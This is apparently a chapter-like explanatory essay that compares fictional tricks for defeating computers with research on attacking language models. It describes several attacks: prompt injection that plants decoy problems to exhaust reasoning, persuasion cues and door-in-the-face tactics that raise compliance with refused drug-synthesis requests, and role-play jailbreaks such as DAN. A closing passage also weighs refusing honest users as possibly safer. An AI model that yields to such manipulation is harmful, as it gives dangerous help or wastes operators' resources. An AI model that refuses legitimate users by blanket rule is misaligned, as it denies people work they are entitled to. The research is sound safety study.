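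Bae made a non-circular counterpart of every circular system by replacing the references that made it circular with constants, so that C, for example, refers to two and two. Bae chose constants that left the solution and the correct answer unchanged. A second kind of counterpart kept all the logical conditions but expressed them as formulas about named variables, so no statement referred to the truth of another.

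Bae tested four open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On average, they wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on the circular systems than on the non-circular twins. They were right on 32 per cent of the circular systems and 72 per cent of the twins.

The results on the formula versions count against the explanation that the circular puzzles are harder and a confused model picks whichever label sounds like confusion. The formulas were harder still, with only 18 per cent correct, but models falsely called them inconsistent 36.4 points less often than the circular systems. When models got the formulas wrong, they most often said that the answer was underdetermined. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the gap either. Bae compared each circular prompt with a non-circular one that was about equally predictable to the same model as text,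 and the difference was 37.1 points. The gap also remained when the puzzles described registers that were on or off and never used the word "true".

Self-reference alone doesn't seem to be the trigger. In a set of 64 natural-language items, Bae compared self-referring sentences that propagation could settle with ones it couldn't. False verdicts of inconsistency were 23.4 points more frequent in the second group. This part of the explanation is less secure than the main result because the set is small and its items are not fully independent.

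The gap also varied widely between models. It was 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama, but only 11.6 for each of the other two, and for the smaller Llama it could have been chance. All four were open models tested with a single style of prompt, and Bae notes that closed models, or reasoning models trained on similar puzzles, may behave differently. When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of the labels stayed the same, although the gap between circular and non-circular systems remained about 30 points.

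Still, the models in these experiments failed by giving wrong verdicts. Only 4.0 per cent of all responses lacked a usable verdict, including those that hit the length limit. Bae also looked inside the networks for something like strain, predicting that circular systems would cause larger changes to the model's internal state in its late layers. Overall, they didn't. The correct answer was easier to read from the internal state for the non-circular twins, but only for those that propagation could settle in a single step. The gap in verdicts was just as large for the other twins, so how easily the answer could be read can't fully explain it.

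The models seem to rely on a rule of thumb that circular statements about truth are paradoxical. This rule gives the right answer for the liar sentence, so it is hard to detect with a test that contains only real paradoxes. Bae's models answered "inconsistent" on 64 per cent of the circular systems that had no solution, but also on 43 per cent of those that had one.

Someone who asks a model whether a set of rules that refer to one another is workable could be told of a conflict that doesn't exist. Bae suggests translating such rules into formulas and passing them to a separate solver program. Giving the formulas to the model would be a poor fix, since the models did worse on them overall. An attacker would gain little from this error, because it only produces a wrong answer to a logic puzzle.

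### Reasoning that goes on too long

Reasoning models are more vulnerable to something like the fictional loop because the length of their reasoning varies with the question. The simplest trigger is a question with a missing premise. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, count valid answers much as one counts consistent assignments. A question is well posed if its premises allow exactly one valid answer. If removing a premise changes that number, the resulting question has a missing premise, and the sensible reply is to point this out and stop.

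Fan and colleagues removed necessary numbers from 582 school-level maths problems in GSM8K, a standard collection, and built three other sets of unanswerable questions. They compared reasoning models' responses with ordinary models'. On the GSM8K problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,226 tokens on average when the problem was complete and 3,246 when it wasn't. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about 200 either way.

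The extra length helped very little. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap and declined to answer, or asked for more information, in 16.5 per cent of the incomplete problems, compared with 46.9 per cent for GPT-4o. The reasoning text often included an early note that something was missing, followed by rereadings of the question and guesses about what the user meant. When asked for the value of a variable "a" with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

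OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, but it declined 55.7 per cent of the incomplete GSM8K problems, more than any of the ordinary models, and used 838 tokens on average. So the habit probably comes more from how developers train a model than from long reasoning itself. The models tested all date from early 2025 or earlier.

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered problems so that their premises didn't fit together or didn't fit the question. They used an automated search to find versions that produced especially long output from four reasoning models. Their headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response to the original problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions (467 tokens), with its longest response to the altered ones (12,206 tokens).

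The 26-fold figure depends heavily on an unusually short starting point. Fan and colleagues measured an average of 3,200 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on intact MATH problems, and 12,206 tokens is less than four times that. Broken logic lengthened the output of all four models in Wang and colleagues' test, but the other three showed smaller effects on MATH. The longest response grew from 6,775 tokens to 18,011 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 1,039 to 2,198 for OpenAI's o3.

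An attacker can make a model do a lot of unnecessary work without using a contradiction. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) used indirect prompt injection to place solvable but laborious side problems in material that a model consults, such as a web page. The model works through the side problem and then answers the user's question as usual. In one test with o1, the reasoning grew from about 160 tokens to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and every answer was still correct.

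Newer models are not obviously better protected. In a later revision, Kumar and colleagues tested successive models on the same attack. GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Coding agents varied more, with reasoning growing by a factor of up to 12.7 in OpenCode but 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code. All the programs the agents wrote under attack passed their tests.

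### Loops that really do not end

Some language models also got stuck in a more literal version of the endless loop. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) examines models from 2024 that kept repeating the same few tokens and never produced the token that marks the end of an answer.

They prove when such a loop becomes permanent. A model can take in only the most recent w tokens, which make up its context window. Suppose the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same window always produces the same continuation. Suppose also that the output begins with b ordinary tokens and then falls into a cycle of c tokens. Once the output has reached b + c + w tokens without leaving the cycle, the window contains only repetitions of the cycle and is identical to the window c tokens earlier. The model therefore produces the same token as it did then, and the same argument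 applies to every later token.

In an experiment with 100 randomly chosen tokens, the researchers' method caused non-stop repetition in 97 per cent of cases on GPT-4o and 19 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with three other models in between. On a model with no output limit, this would be about as close to Norman's fate as anyone has come. But the model repeats a meaningless string because the string has become its own most likely continuation, not because it is trying to resolve anything. With an output limit, the user would probably just see a timeout or an error about length.

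### Who pays for the extra tokens

In most of these cases, the company running the service bears the loss. Many chatbot users pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so they pay nothing extra for a request that costs the provider a hundred times more than usual. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model usually pays by the token, including for reasoning it may not be able to see. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, an extra 10,000 tokens cost $2.70, and a company could lose a ruinous amount if this happened on every visit to a popular page.

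Other users also have to wait longer. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make reasoning models work at great length. Across ten models, the best version led to an average of 18,759 tokens per response, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions and 11,926 for problems from the American maths competition AIME. The attack therefore used only about 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary hard problems. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the same attack lengthened o1's reasoning only from about 920 tokens to 1,100.

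Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. If a fraction f of requests is malicious and each takes m times as long as an ordinary one, the malicious requests use this share of the computing time:

share = f × m / (f × m + 1 − f)

With responses capped at 32,000 tokens and 10 per cent of requests malicious, the malicious requests took up 64.3 per cent of the server's time, which corresponds to an m of about 16. The server completed 4.28 ordinary requests a minute instead of 8.52. Real services process many requests at once and receive harder questions than the simple factual ones in the simulation, so their numbers will differ. A small share of very long requests should still be able to take up most of a server's time.

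### Limits and filters

The most dependable defence is to limit output. In the same simulation, a cap of 4,000 tokens reduced the attackers' share from 64.3 to 27.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues object that a cap this low also cuts off legitimate answers to difficult questions, which is a fair point when people pay for those answers. A provider could instead set the limit according to the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the effort needed from the user's question, before the model reads anything an outsider could have tampered with.

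Recognising the attack in advance is harder. Liu and colleagues combined a prompt filter with a check on the first 2,000 tokens of output and caught 1.6 per cent of their own attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source guardrails (programs that screen text for jailbreaks and injections), and none flagged the hidden side problems. Guardrails look for forbidden requests and suspicious instructions, and a maths puzzle contains neither. Broken problems may be easier to catch. Kumar and colleagues argue that a consistency check would find the ones Wang and colleagues produced, because they are visibly garbled.

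Cleaning up the outside material before the model reads it gave mixed results. On a set of reasoning tasks, the attack made the model do roughly six times its normal reasoning. Having another model paraphrase the material cut this to at most 1.5 times, but accuracy fell from 60 per cent to between 40 and 50. Removing everything that looked irrelevant should in principle work well against general-purpose side problems, but in the test the extra reasoning remained and the answers became useless. Against side problems woven into the text, it eliminated the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy considerably, because it also removed useful information. Kumar and colleagues also propose monitoring the model's reasoning for work unrelated to the question. They have not tested this, but it seems promising because the wasted effort is written out in full.

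### Why this is not a jailbreak

All of these are denial-of-service attacks. They can make a model produce, say, 20,000 tokens of arithmetic, but none of them gets it to answer a request that it should refuse. They also don't need competing objectives, because the developer trained the model to keep working through a problem. Long reasoning could conceivably weaken or strengthen refusals, but experiments that measure length and accuracy can't show whether it does.

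In fiction, a paradox usually both disables the machine and frees whatever it was guarding. When Norman stops working, his prisoners go free. Exhausting a language model doesn't release what it was guarding. A closer match is Dickson's Brain, whose overload endangered everyone who depended on it, including the man who had posed the puzzle.

These attacks resemble the fictional ones, but the researchers' own accounts point to other origins. Kumar and colleagues say they were inspired by algorithmic complexity attacks, an older computer security technique that feeds a program the inputs it handles most slowly. Hammouri and colleagues came across their loops while sending nonsense questions to a system that retrieves documents. Fan and colleagues open with a line about Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that ponders the meaning of life and answers "forty-two",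 and in a footnote they compare this with DeepSeek-R1's answer of 2. But the footnote is a joke about a result they already had, so it is much weaker evidence of influence than Kumar and colleagues' explicit statement of what inspired them.

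## Persuasion and which appeals change a model's answer

The persuasion trope conflates argument with authority. Kirk refutes the M-5 using premises it already accepts, so his conclusion would follow no matter who made the argument. Nomad at first obeys Kirk only because it mistakes him for its creator, and Kirk gives no reasons for his orders.

People change their minds when they hear a good reason, but also when the speaker is important, flattering or a relative. With a language model, researchers can test the effects of argument and social pressure separately. To test social pressure, they keep the request the same and change only who is asking or what other people supposedly do. To test argument, they keep the speaker the same and vary the quality of the reasons. For requests that models refuse, there is plenty of evidence from tests of social pressure and almost none from tests of argument.

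### Seven appeals that work on people

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of social pressure on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The seven come from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper: authority, commitment (acting consistently with what one has already done), liking, reciprocity (returning favours), scarcity, social proof (doing what others do) and unity (a shared identity, such as family). The user asked the model either to call them a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic.

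Every persuasive message had a matched control of similar length, tone and context, because any extra sentence might change the answer, whether or not it is persuasive. In the authority pair, for example, the user says someone has assured them that the model will help. That person is a famous AI developer in the persuasive version and someone who knows nothing about AI in the control. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of two requests, seven principles and two versions, or 28,000 in total. GPT-4o mini itself graded whether each answer complied, after the researchers had checked a sample of its grades by hand.

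Compliance averaged 33.3 per cent with the control messages and 72.0 per cent with the persuasive ones. It rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was the comparison that used flattery with the lidocaine request, where the model had already complied with 99.9 per cent of the control messages.

The effect shrank as the team widened the test. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase in compliance fell from 38.7 to 28.4 percentage points. On GPT-4o, a larger model, 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle were uninformative because the model either always complied with the control or never complied with either version. In the other 54,000 conversations, compliance rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

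*Call Me A Jerk* begins with HAL's refusal to obey Bowman in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and ends by suggesting that HAL might have opened the door if Bowman had first asked for a smaller favour, or had told HAL that it felt like family. But the researchers took the appeals they tested from decades of research on people, and used HAL as an illustration.

### Three reasoning models

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026) reports a stricter version of the experiment. The team tested three models that reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making a regulated substance. The team took six substances from US government lists, each from a different category, and ran 500 conversations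 for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total.

Newer models often hedge, so the grading had three levels. An answer that named ingredients but left out quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and one that included such details counted as full compliance. The headline rates include both partial and full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), which includes an interview with the researchers, reports that human raters checked 70 of the conversations.

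Compliance rose from 35.3 per cent with the controls to 51.3 per cent with persuasion. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model complied, first for the control and then for the persuasive version.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances (2026) |
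|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert replaces an unknown person | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | An easier request of the same kind comes first | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | More effort spent on a favour for the model | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | A short time limit | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
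| Social proof | A claim that many others do the same | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | A family tie | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |

Commitment had the largest effect in 2026, accounting for about a third of the total increase. The average increase for the other six principles was about 12 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking, since the size of each effect depends a lot on how they worded the principle.

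The effect may have been smaller in 2026 because the models were newer, because they reasoned before answering, or because the requests were harder than a request for an insult. The models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks identifying the tactic, such as that the user was trying to butter the model up. In Dolan's article, Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic. To make time pressure work on the newer models, they had to mention the deadline in passing among a lot of dull technical information.

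If the team discarded wordings that models identified as manipulation, the experiment shows that some version of each appeal works, but an attacker's first attempt could easily do worse. The team also ran a pilot and kept only substances that models neither always refused nor always helped with. This makes sense for measuring a difference, but it favours finding one, and the 16-point average describes only borderline requests. All the messages were in English.

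### Compared with simply asking

A matched control shows what a cue adds to a message, but testing whether persuasion is a useful attack requires comparing it with the plain request. Meincke and colleagues' figures allow this comparison because the control for commitment is the request with nothing before it.

In the 2025 experiment, the plain requests got an insult 19 per cent of the time and lidocaine instructions 1 per cent of the time. Every persuasive message got higher rates of compliance, but so did most of the controls. The control for flattery, which compliments humans on being more impressive than other animals, got lidocaine instructions almost every time. Compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7 to 99.9 per cent across the seven controls, so changes that the researchers meant to be neutral affected compliance far more than the average persuasive cue did.

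The 2026 figures are weaker evidence that persuasion works. Across the three models, the plain question got compliance in 47 per cent of conversations on average. The persuasive versions of authority (35 per cent), liking (26 per cent), reciprocity (31 per cent) and unity (45 per cent) all got less. Scarcity and social proof got more compliance than the plain question, but so did their controls.

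In the test of unity, the control has a woman the model's character has never seen before walk up and ask how to make the substance. In the persuasive version, the woman is the character's sister. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that this change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one steroid from 6 to 66 per cent. Much of the difference may come from the stranger lowering compliance, because a stranger who asks about making drugs is suspicious and the sister's average was close to that of the plain question.

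This weakens the claim that ordinary persuasion is a generally effective way around a refusal, but not the finding that the cues matter. A difference of one or two words in a message changed what the models did, consistently across three companies, and a developer would want to know about it.

### Asking for too much first

Til Jordan used the plain request as the baseline when testing a different technique from social psychology, door-in-the-face. The persuader makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. In the original 1975 experiment, Cialdini and colleagues found that this raised compliance with the smaller request from 16.7 to 50 per cent. Later studies of people mostly found a much smaller effect.

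Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The 60 questions each asked for a single negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. The large version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and add that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. Each conversation ended with the same small question, but there were four ways of getting to it:

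- **Cold:** the small question was the whole conversation.
- **Door in the face:** the model first received the large version, which it normally refused.
- **Warm-up:** the model first answered a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the model first received, and normally refused, the large version of a question on another topic.

Jordan ran each question ten times in each condition on each model. Two models from other companies graded every answer, and an answer counted as compliance only if both classified it that way. The table gives the compliance rates for three of the conditions (in per cent) and the change from the cold question to the door-in-the-face version (in percentage points).

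| Model | Cold | Warm-up | Door in the face | Change from cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
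| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The technique more than doubled compliance on Opus 5 and almost eliminated it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models complied at similar rates without it. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Model size and release date don't explain the pattern, since Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.5 and showed a smaller effect.

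The warm-up condition would have been a misleading baseline, although it looks like a reasonable control. Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points overall. Compared with the warm-up, the technique would appear to raise Haiku 4.5's compliance from 0.3 to 13.8 per cent, but asking Haiku directly produced higher compliance than the technique did. Using the warm-up as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

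Jordan used the unrelated refusal to separate the effect of having just refused something from the effect of retreating from a larger request. On Opus 5, refusing something unrelated raised compliance with the small question by 16.8 points, and making the refused request a larger version of the same question added another 19.7 points. On Haiku 4.5, the related refusal lowered compliance by 16 points, and an unrelated one lowered it further. Compliance was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one on every model, so retreating from a larger request does seem to have some general benefit. Models vary much more in how they react to having just refused something, and that reaction usually determines whether the technique raises or lowers compliance.

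### Asking for something different

Jordan's questions draw unusual refusals. A model that won't name the most complacent advertising agency declines mostly because it has no good basis for a judgement, and the answer could do little harm. To see whether the technique works on more typical refusals, Jordan tried it on six of the models with requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

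No model showed a significant gain. The largest increase was 4 points, for GPT-5 mini, while Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. This part of the experiment is smaller, with one conversation per condition for each of 399 pairings of a model and a request, but the change of direction on Opus 5 is clear.

Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan therefore had 265 refused requests of this kind rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. For example, a request for a fake product review might become a question about how fake reviews mislead shoppers. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 29, based on how often the models had refused the originals.

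This is by far the largest effect in the study, but it doesn't involve persuasion. The rewritten request asks for less, so the user who wanted a fake review still doesn't have one. The models were distinguishing between explaining something and supplying it, which is roughly what their developers would want. The cause is somewhat uncertain because Jordan didn't test a rewrite that changed the wording but still asked for the usable content. Jordan also left out the most harmful requests.

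### Human habits or sensitivity to wording

Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour they found "parahuman", meaning that a model acts as if it had human motives, without claiming that it feels them. They trace it first to the training data, which contains many passages in which people defer to experts, return favours and make exceptions for their families. A model trained to predict such text learns that agreement tends to follow a request from an expert. Later training may strengthen the pattern, because the people who rate a model's answers prefer polite and cooperative ones. This would be a case of competing objectives, in which the social habits a model has learned work against its refusal.

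The explanation is plausible, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it. Jordan's results also show that learning human habits from human text can't be the whole explanation, because all nine models learned from human text, yet the same technique helped on one and backfired on another. The companies' later training is an obvious possible cause of the difference.

Commitment, the strongest of the seven principles, may not need a social explanation. When the conversation already contains a full answer to a similar question, another full answer is a likely continuation. Jordan similarly proposes that a model that has refused a request tends to continue that policy in its next reply. After refusing to give an outrageous ranking, a model can offer a harmless opinion without changing its policy, but it can't refuse forbidden instructions and then provide a smaller set of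 them without doing so.

A sceptic could go further and say that "persuasion" is too grand a word for sensitivity to wording. The best evidence for this view comes from conformity experiments, in which a model sees several other speakers give a wrong answer and often switches to it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) points out that these experiments both introduce speakers and repeat the wrong answer. To separate the two, Hu and Qu showed six small open models the same wrong answer six times without attributing it to any speaker.

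The models gave up 66.5 per cent of their correct answers when shown unattributed lines repeating a wrong one, compared with 10.3 per cent when simply asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4 per cent, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent. Most of the apparent peer pressure therefore did not depend on mentioning peers. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference, with no person mentioned, had about the same effect as citing the professors. Repeating an answer option that didn't exist had little effect, so the models were not just copying whatever they saw most often.

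Hu and Qu's experiment tested factual questions on models with at most 9 billion parameters, so its results can't be applied directly to refusals by commercial models. The matched pairs in the Wharton experiments also partly answer the objection, because they change the speaker and keep nearly all the wording. In Dolan's article, Meincke and Shapiro say that telling a model that a survey of people recommended something made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect. That would be odd if only the wording mattered. However, they give no figures, and the social proof message in their 2025 experiment cited a survey of language models and did raise compliance.

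The two views may not be very far apart, since a model can only be sensitive to words like "sister" and "professor" because of how people use them. But they predict different things. If models had something like human social psychology, appeals that work on people should work on models in roughly the same way. So far, what works on people has been an unreliable guide to what works on models, since the effect of an appeal varies with its wording and sometimes reverses from one model to another.

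### Good reasons and bad ones

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to use persuasion as a jailbreak in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques, including both reasons, such as logical appeals, and social cues, such as endorsements from authorities. They then trained a model to rewrite refused requests using each technique, because GPT-4's safeguards sometimes weakened the requests it was asked to rewrite. The rewritten requests succeeded more often than the originals on the models of the time. This had changed by late 2025, when *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested five of the techniques, including logical appeal, evidence and authority, and found that all of them performed poorly against strong safeguards.

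A logical appeal of this sort only has to sound logical. Most of the research on whether models respond to the actual quality of an argument concerns opinions and facts. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) found that models could tell good arguments from bad ones about as well as people. But a model may recognise a bad argument when asked about it and still give in to it in a debate.

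An early experiment suggests that fallacies can persuade a model more often than sound reasoning does. *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 debate a persuader that used one or the other. GPT-4 came to agree with the fallacious persuader in 67 per cent of cases and with the logical one in 37 per cent, the reverse of what Kirk's method requires. However, the debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether the school day should be longer, so a model that changed its mind had not necessarily made a mistake.

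Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested models on factual questions with one correct answer. They first checked that a model knew the answer, then that it didn't accept the wrong answer when somebody merely asserted it. They then presented up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same fallacy. On one set of questions, GPT-4 kept the right answer through all three rounds in 77 per cent of cases when the arguments were circular, but in only 39 per cent when they appealed to authority. The largest Llama 3.1 model kept the right answer in 81 per cent of cases against appeals to authority, but in only 19 per cent against equivocation, which means using one word in two senses.

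A fallacious argument can succeed where a bare assertion has failed, and which one succeeds depends on the model. It is less clear that the fallacies themselves changed the answers. The program that wrote the arguments could use invented facts as well as true ones, so some models may have reasoned sensibly from false information. The experiment also didn't test sound arguments for comparison.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined how often models switch to an answer the user favours, and found that reasoning before answering protected correct answers more than incorrect ones. This difference is desirable, since a model should be harder to sway when it is right. Appeals to authority made the models switch more often, whether their original answer was correct or incorrect.

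### Separating evidence from pressure

The design that comes closest to separating Kirk's two methods is in Guo and Cui (2026), *BeliefScope*. They wrote 36 scenarios, each with a claim for the model to judge, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. A message could add a relevant fact, or pressure from someone with a stake in the answer, or both, or neither. The added fact and the pressure always favoured the same conclusion. The effect of each is then an average of two differences:

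evidence effect = ½ × [(evidence only − neither) + (both − pressure only)]

pressure effect = ½ × [(pressure only − neither) + (both − evidence only)]

Suppose a model puts the probability that a patient needs antibiotics at 40 per cent with neither evidence nor pressure, 70 per cent with evidence alone, 50 per cent with pressure alone and 75 per cent with both. Evidence raises the estimate by 30 points without pressure and 25 points with it, an average of 27.5. Pressure raises it by 10 points without evidence and 5 points with it, an average of 7.5. The model is therefore responding mainly to evidence. A researcher who compared only the conditions with neither and with both would see a 35-point change but could not tell which of the two had caused it.

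Guo and Cui applied the method to small open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The differences they found between models were not very stable, and some changed when they altered the control messages, how the software picked tokens, or the format of the answer. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes pushed its answer in the opposite direction from the pressure. That isn't good judgement either, because the answer of a model that does the reverse of whatever a manager wants still depends on what the manager wants.

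### Arguing with a refusal

Unlike these experiments on argument, *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that the model refuses. One model had five turns to persuade another to write a persuasive essay for a false or discredited claim, such as that the Earth is flat or that the Holocaust did not happen. The attacking model was instructed to make a new argument each turn and, if refused, to ask for the essay as the work of a fictional character. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both roles, including against themselves.

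The attackers obtained an essay in about 29 per cent of the 540 conversations. The rate was 65 per cent when Opus argued with another copy of Opus, and zero when Grok argued with Grok. The topic mattered at least as much. Creationism and a flat Earth were fairly easy, while Holocaust denial produced one essay in 90 conversations. (Qwen wouldn't even ask for that essay in its opening message, so some of those failures tell us nothing about the model on the other side.)

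Some of the attackers' arguments were close to Kirk's. In one conversation, Opus told Qwen that refusing to state a view prevents readers from evaluating it and so closes off knowledge. This accuses the model of violating a value it presumably holds, much as Kirk tells Landru that it is harming the Body. The argument failed, and Qwen never produced an essay on the topic, which was a supposed racial hierarchy of intelligence. In other conversations, the attacker claimed that other AI systems routinely handled the same request, which is social proof rather than a reason.

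Because the attackers mixed arguments, social pressure and fiction, there is no way to tell which of them worked. There was also no control in which the attacker simply repeated the request, which would have been worth including because 6 per cent of first replies already contained an essay. If each of the five replies had an independent 6 per cent chance of containing one, about 27 per cent of conversations would include an essay by the end, which is close to the actual result. But the proportion had already reached 22 per cent after two turns, when repetition alone would give about 12, so something in the second message probably did help.

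Nobody appears to have tested sound arguments and bare social cues separately on the same refused requests, which would settle the matter. Such an experiment could use Guo and Cui's four conditions. A reader asking the library's chatbot for the ending of a detective novel, which it must not reveal, could give a good reason (they are translating the book and already have the full text), an empty one (all the other chatbots reveal it), both, or neither.

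The chatbot cannot check whether the reader is a translator. The M-5 could check Kirk's claim, whereas a chatbot often has only the user's word. A model that complies when given a good reason will therefore also comply when a liar invents one, and it may be safer to refuse both the honest user and the liar. A fairer test of Kirk's method would use arguments that rely only on the rule and on facts the model already has. For instance, the reader could point out that the rule covers novels and that *The Mousetrap* is a play.

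## Role inversion and changing who the model takes itself to be

Kirk's usual argument applies a machine's rule to a new case, while role inversion keeps the rule and changes who the participants are supposed to be or what situation they are in. Suppose again that a library's chatbot must not reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader might claim to be the head librarian, who is allowed to hear any ending, or ask the chatbot to play a ghost that gives away every plot. The reader might also announce a game in which every rule means its opposite, so that the chatbot must now reveal the ending.

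### False makers, second characters and reversed settings

Claiming to be the machine's maker is the tactic closest to the fiction. Nomad in "The Changeling" and Joshua in *WarGames* each have one master, and anyone they mistake for him gains his authority. A language model has no such master to impersonate. It receives a user's claim to be the developer as an ordinary message, and a well-trained model should treat it as one. But training doesn't guarantee this, and the claim is easy to make.

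Stories about outwitting computers less often give the machine a second character. Kirk tells Nomad that it is imperfect, but he never asks it to be someone else. Fiction about freeing machines is a closer match. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a visitor comes to a robot factory hoping to free the robots, who later revolt and kill almost everyone. People who write second characters for chatbots tend to borrow the idea of liberation without the revolt.

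Reversing the setting resembles the confusion in *WarGames*, where Joshua treats a real missile launch as a move in a game. A model makes much the same mistake when it gives out usable instructions because the user called the request a story. The M-5 makes the opposite mistake when it fires real weapons during an exercise, as does a model that won't write a villain's threats for a novelist. The model therefore has to judge whether the text would be dangerous outside the story, since refusing all fiction or treating it all as harmless would lead to one mistake or the other.

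### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known second character is DAN, short for "do anything now". Science News Explores' *'Jailbreaks' bring out the evil side of chatbots* reports that it appeared on the discussion site Reddit within a month of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Somebody had written a very long request, in ordinary English, telling ChatGPT to play an AI free of the usual restrictions. The writer presented OpenAI's rules as rules for a different character instead of disputing them. ChatGPT was much more likely to give harmful information while playing DAN.

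As such prompts spread, OpenAI patched its model and users wrote new ones. They numbered successive versions of DAN, reaching at least DAN 7.0, and invented other characters. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes Jailbreak Chat, a website that computer science student Alex Albert set up in early 2023. Visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked. One prompt asked ChatGPT to play an evil confidant, who cheerfully explained how to pick a lock, which ChatGPT normally declined to do.

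By April 2023 the evil confidant prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. This is evidence that such prompts quickly became less effective, although it concerns a different character from DAN and comes from a reporter's description, not a measured compliance rate. Albert also told Metz about a prompt that cast GPT-4 as a translator and could still elicit forbidden instructions. A translator has no rebellious personality, so the character evidently didn't have to be wicked for the prompt to work.

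In October 2023 researchers at the University of Maryland released AutoDAN, a program that writes readable jailbreaks one word at a time. It looks for words that both fit the sentence and make an agreeable reply more likely. Its name is a tribute to the Reddit post, but the method doesn't need a character. GPT-4 was especially resistant to it, according to Science News Explores.

No compliance rates appear to have been published for the original DAN text on the models of late 2026. A refusal would not be very informative anyway, because developers have had four years to train their models on that text, and a model that recognises it may still adopt a new character. Newer attacks that use fiction are a better test, and some of them worked well on models released in 2025.

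### The wronged machine

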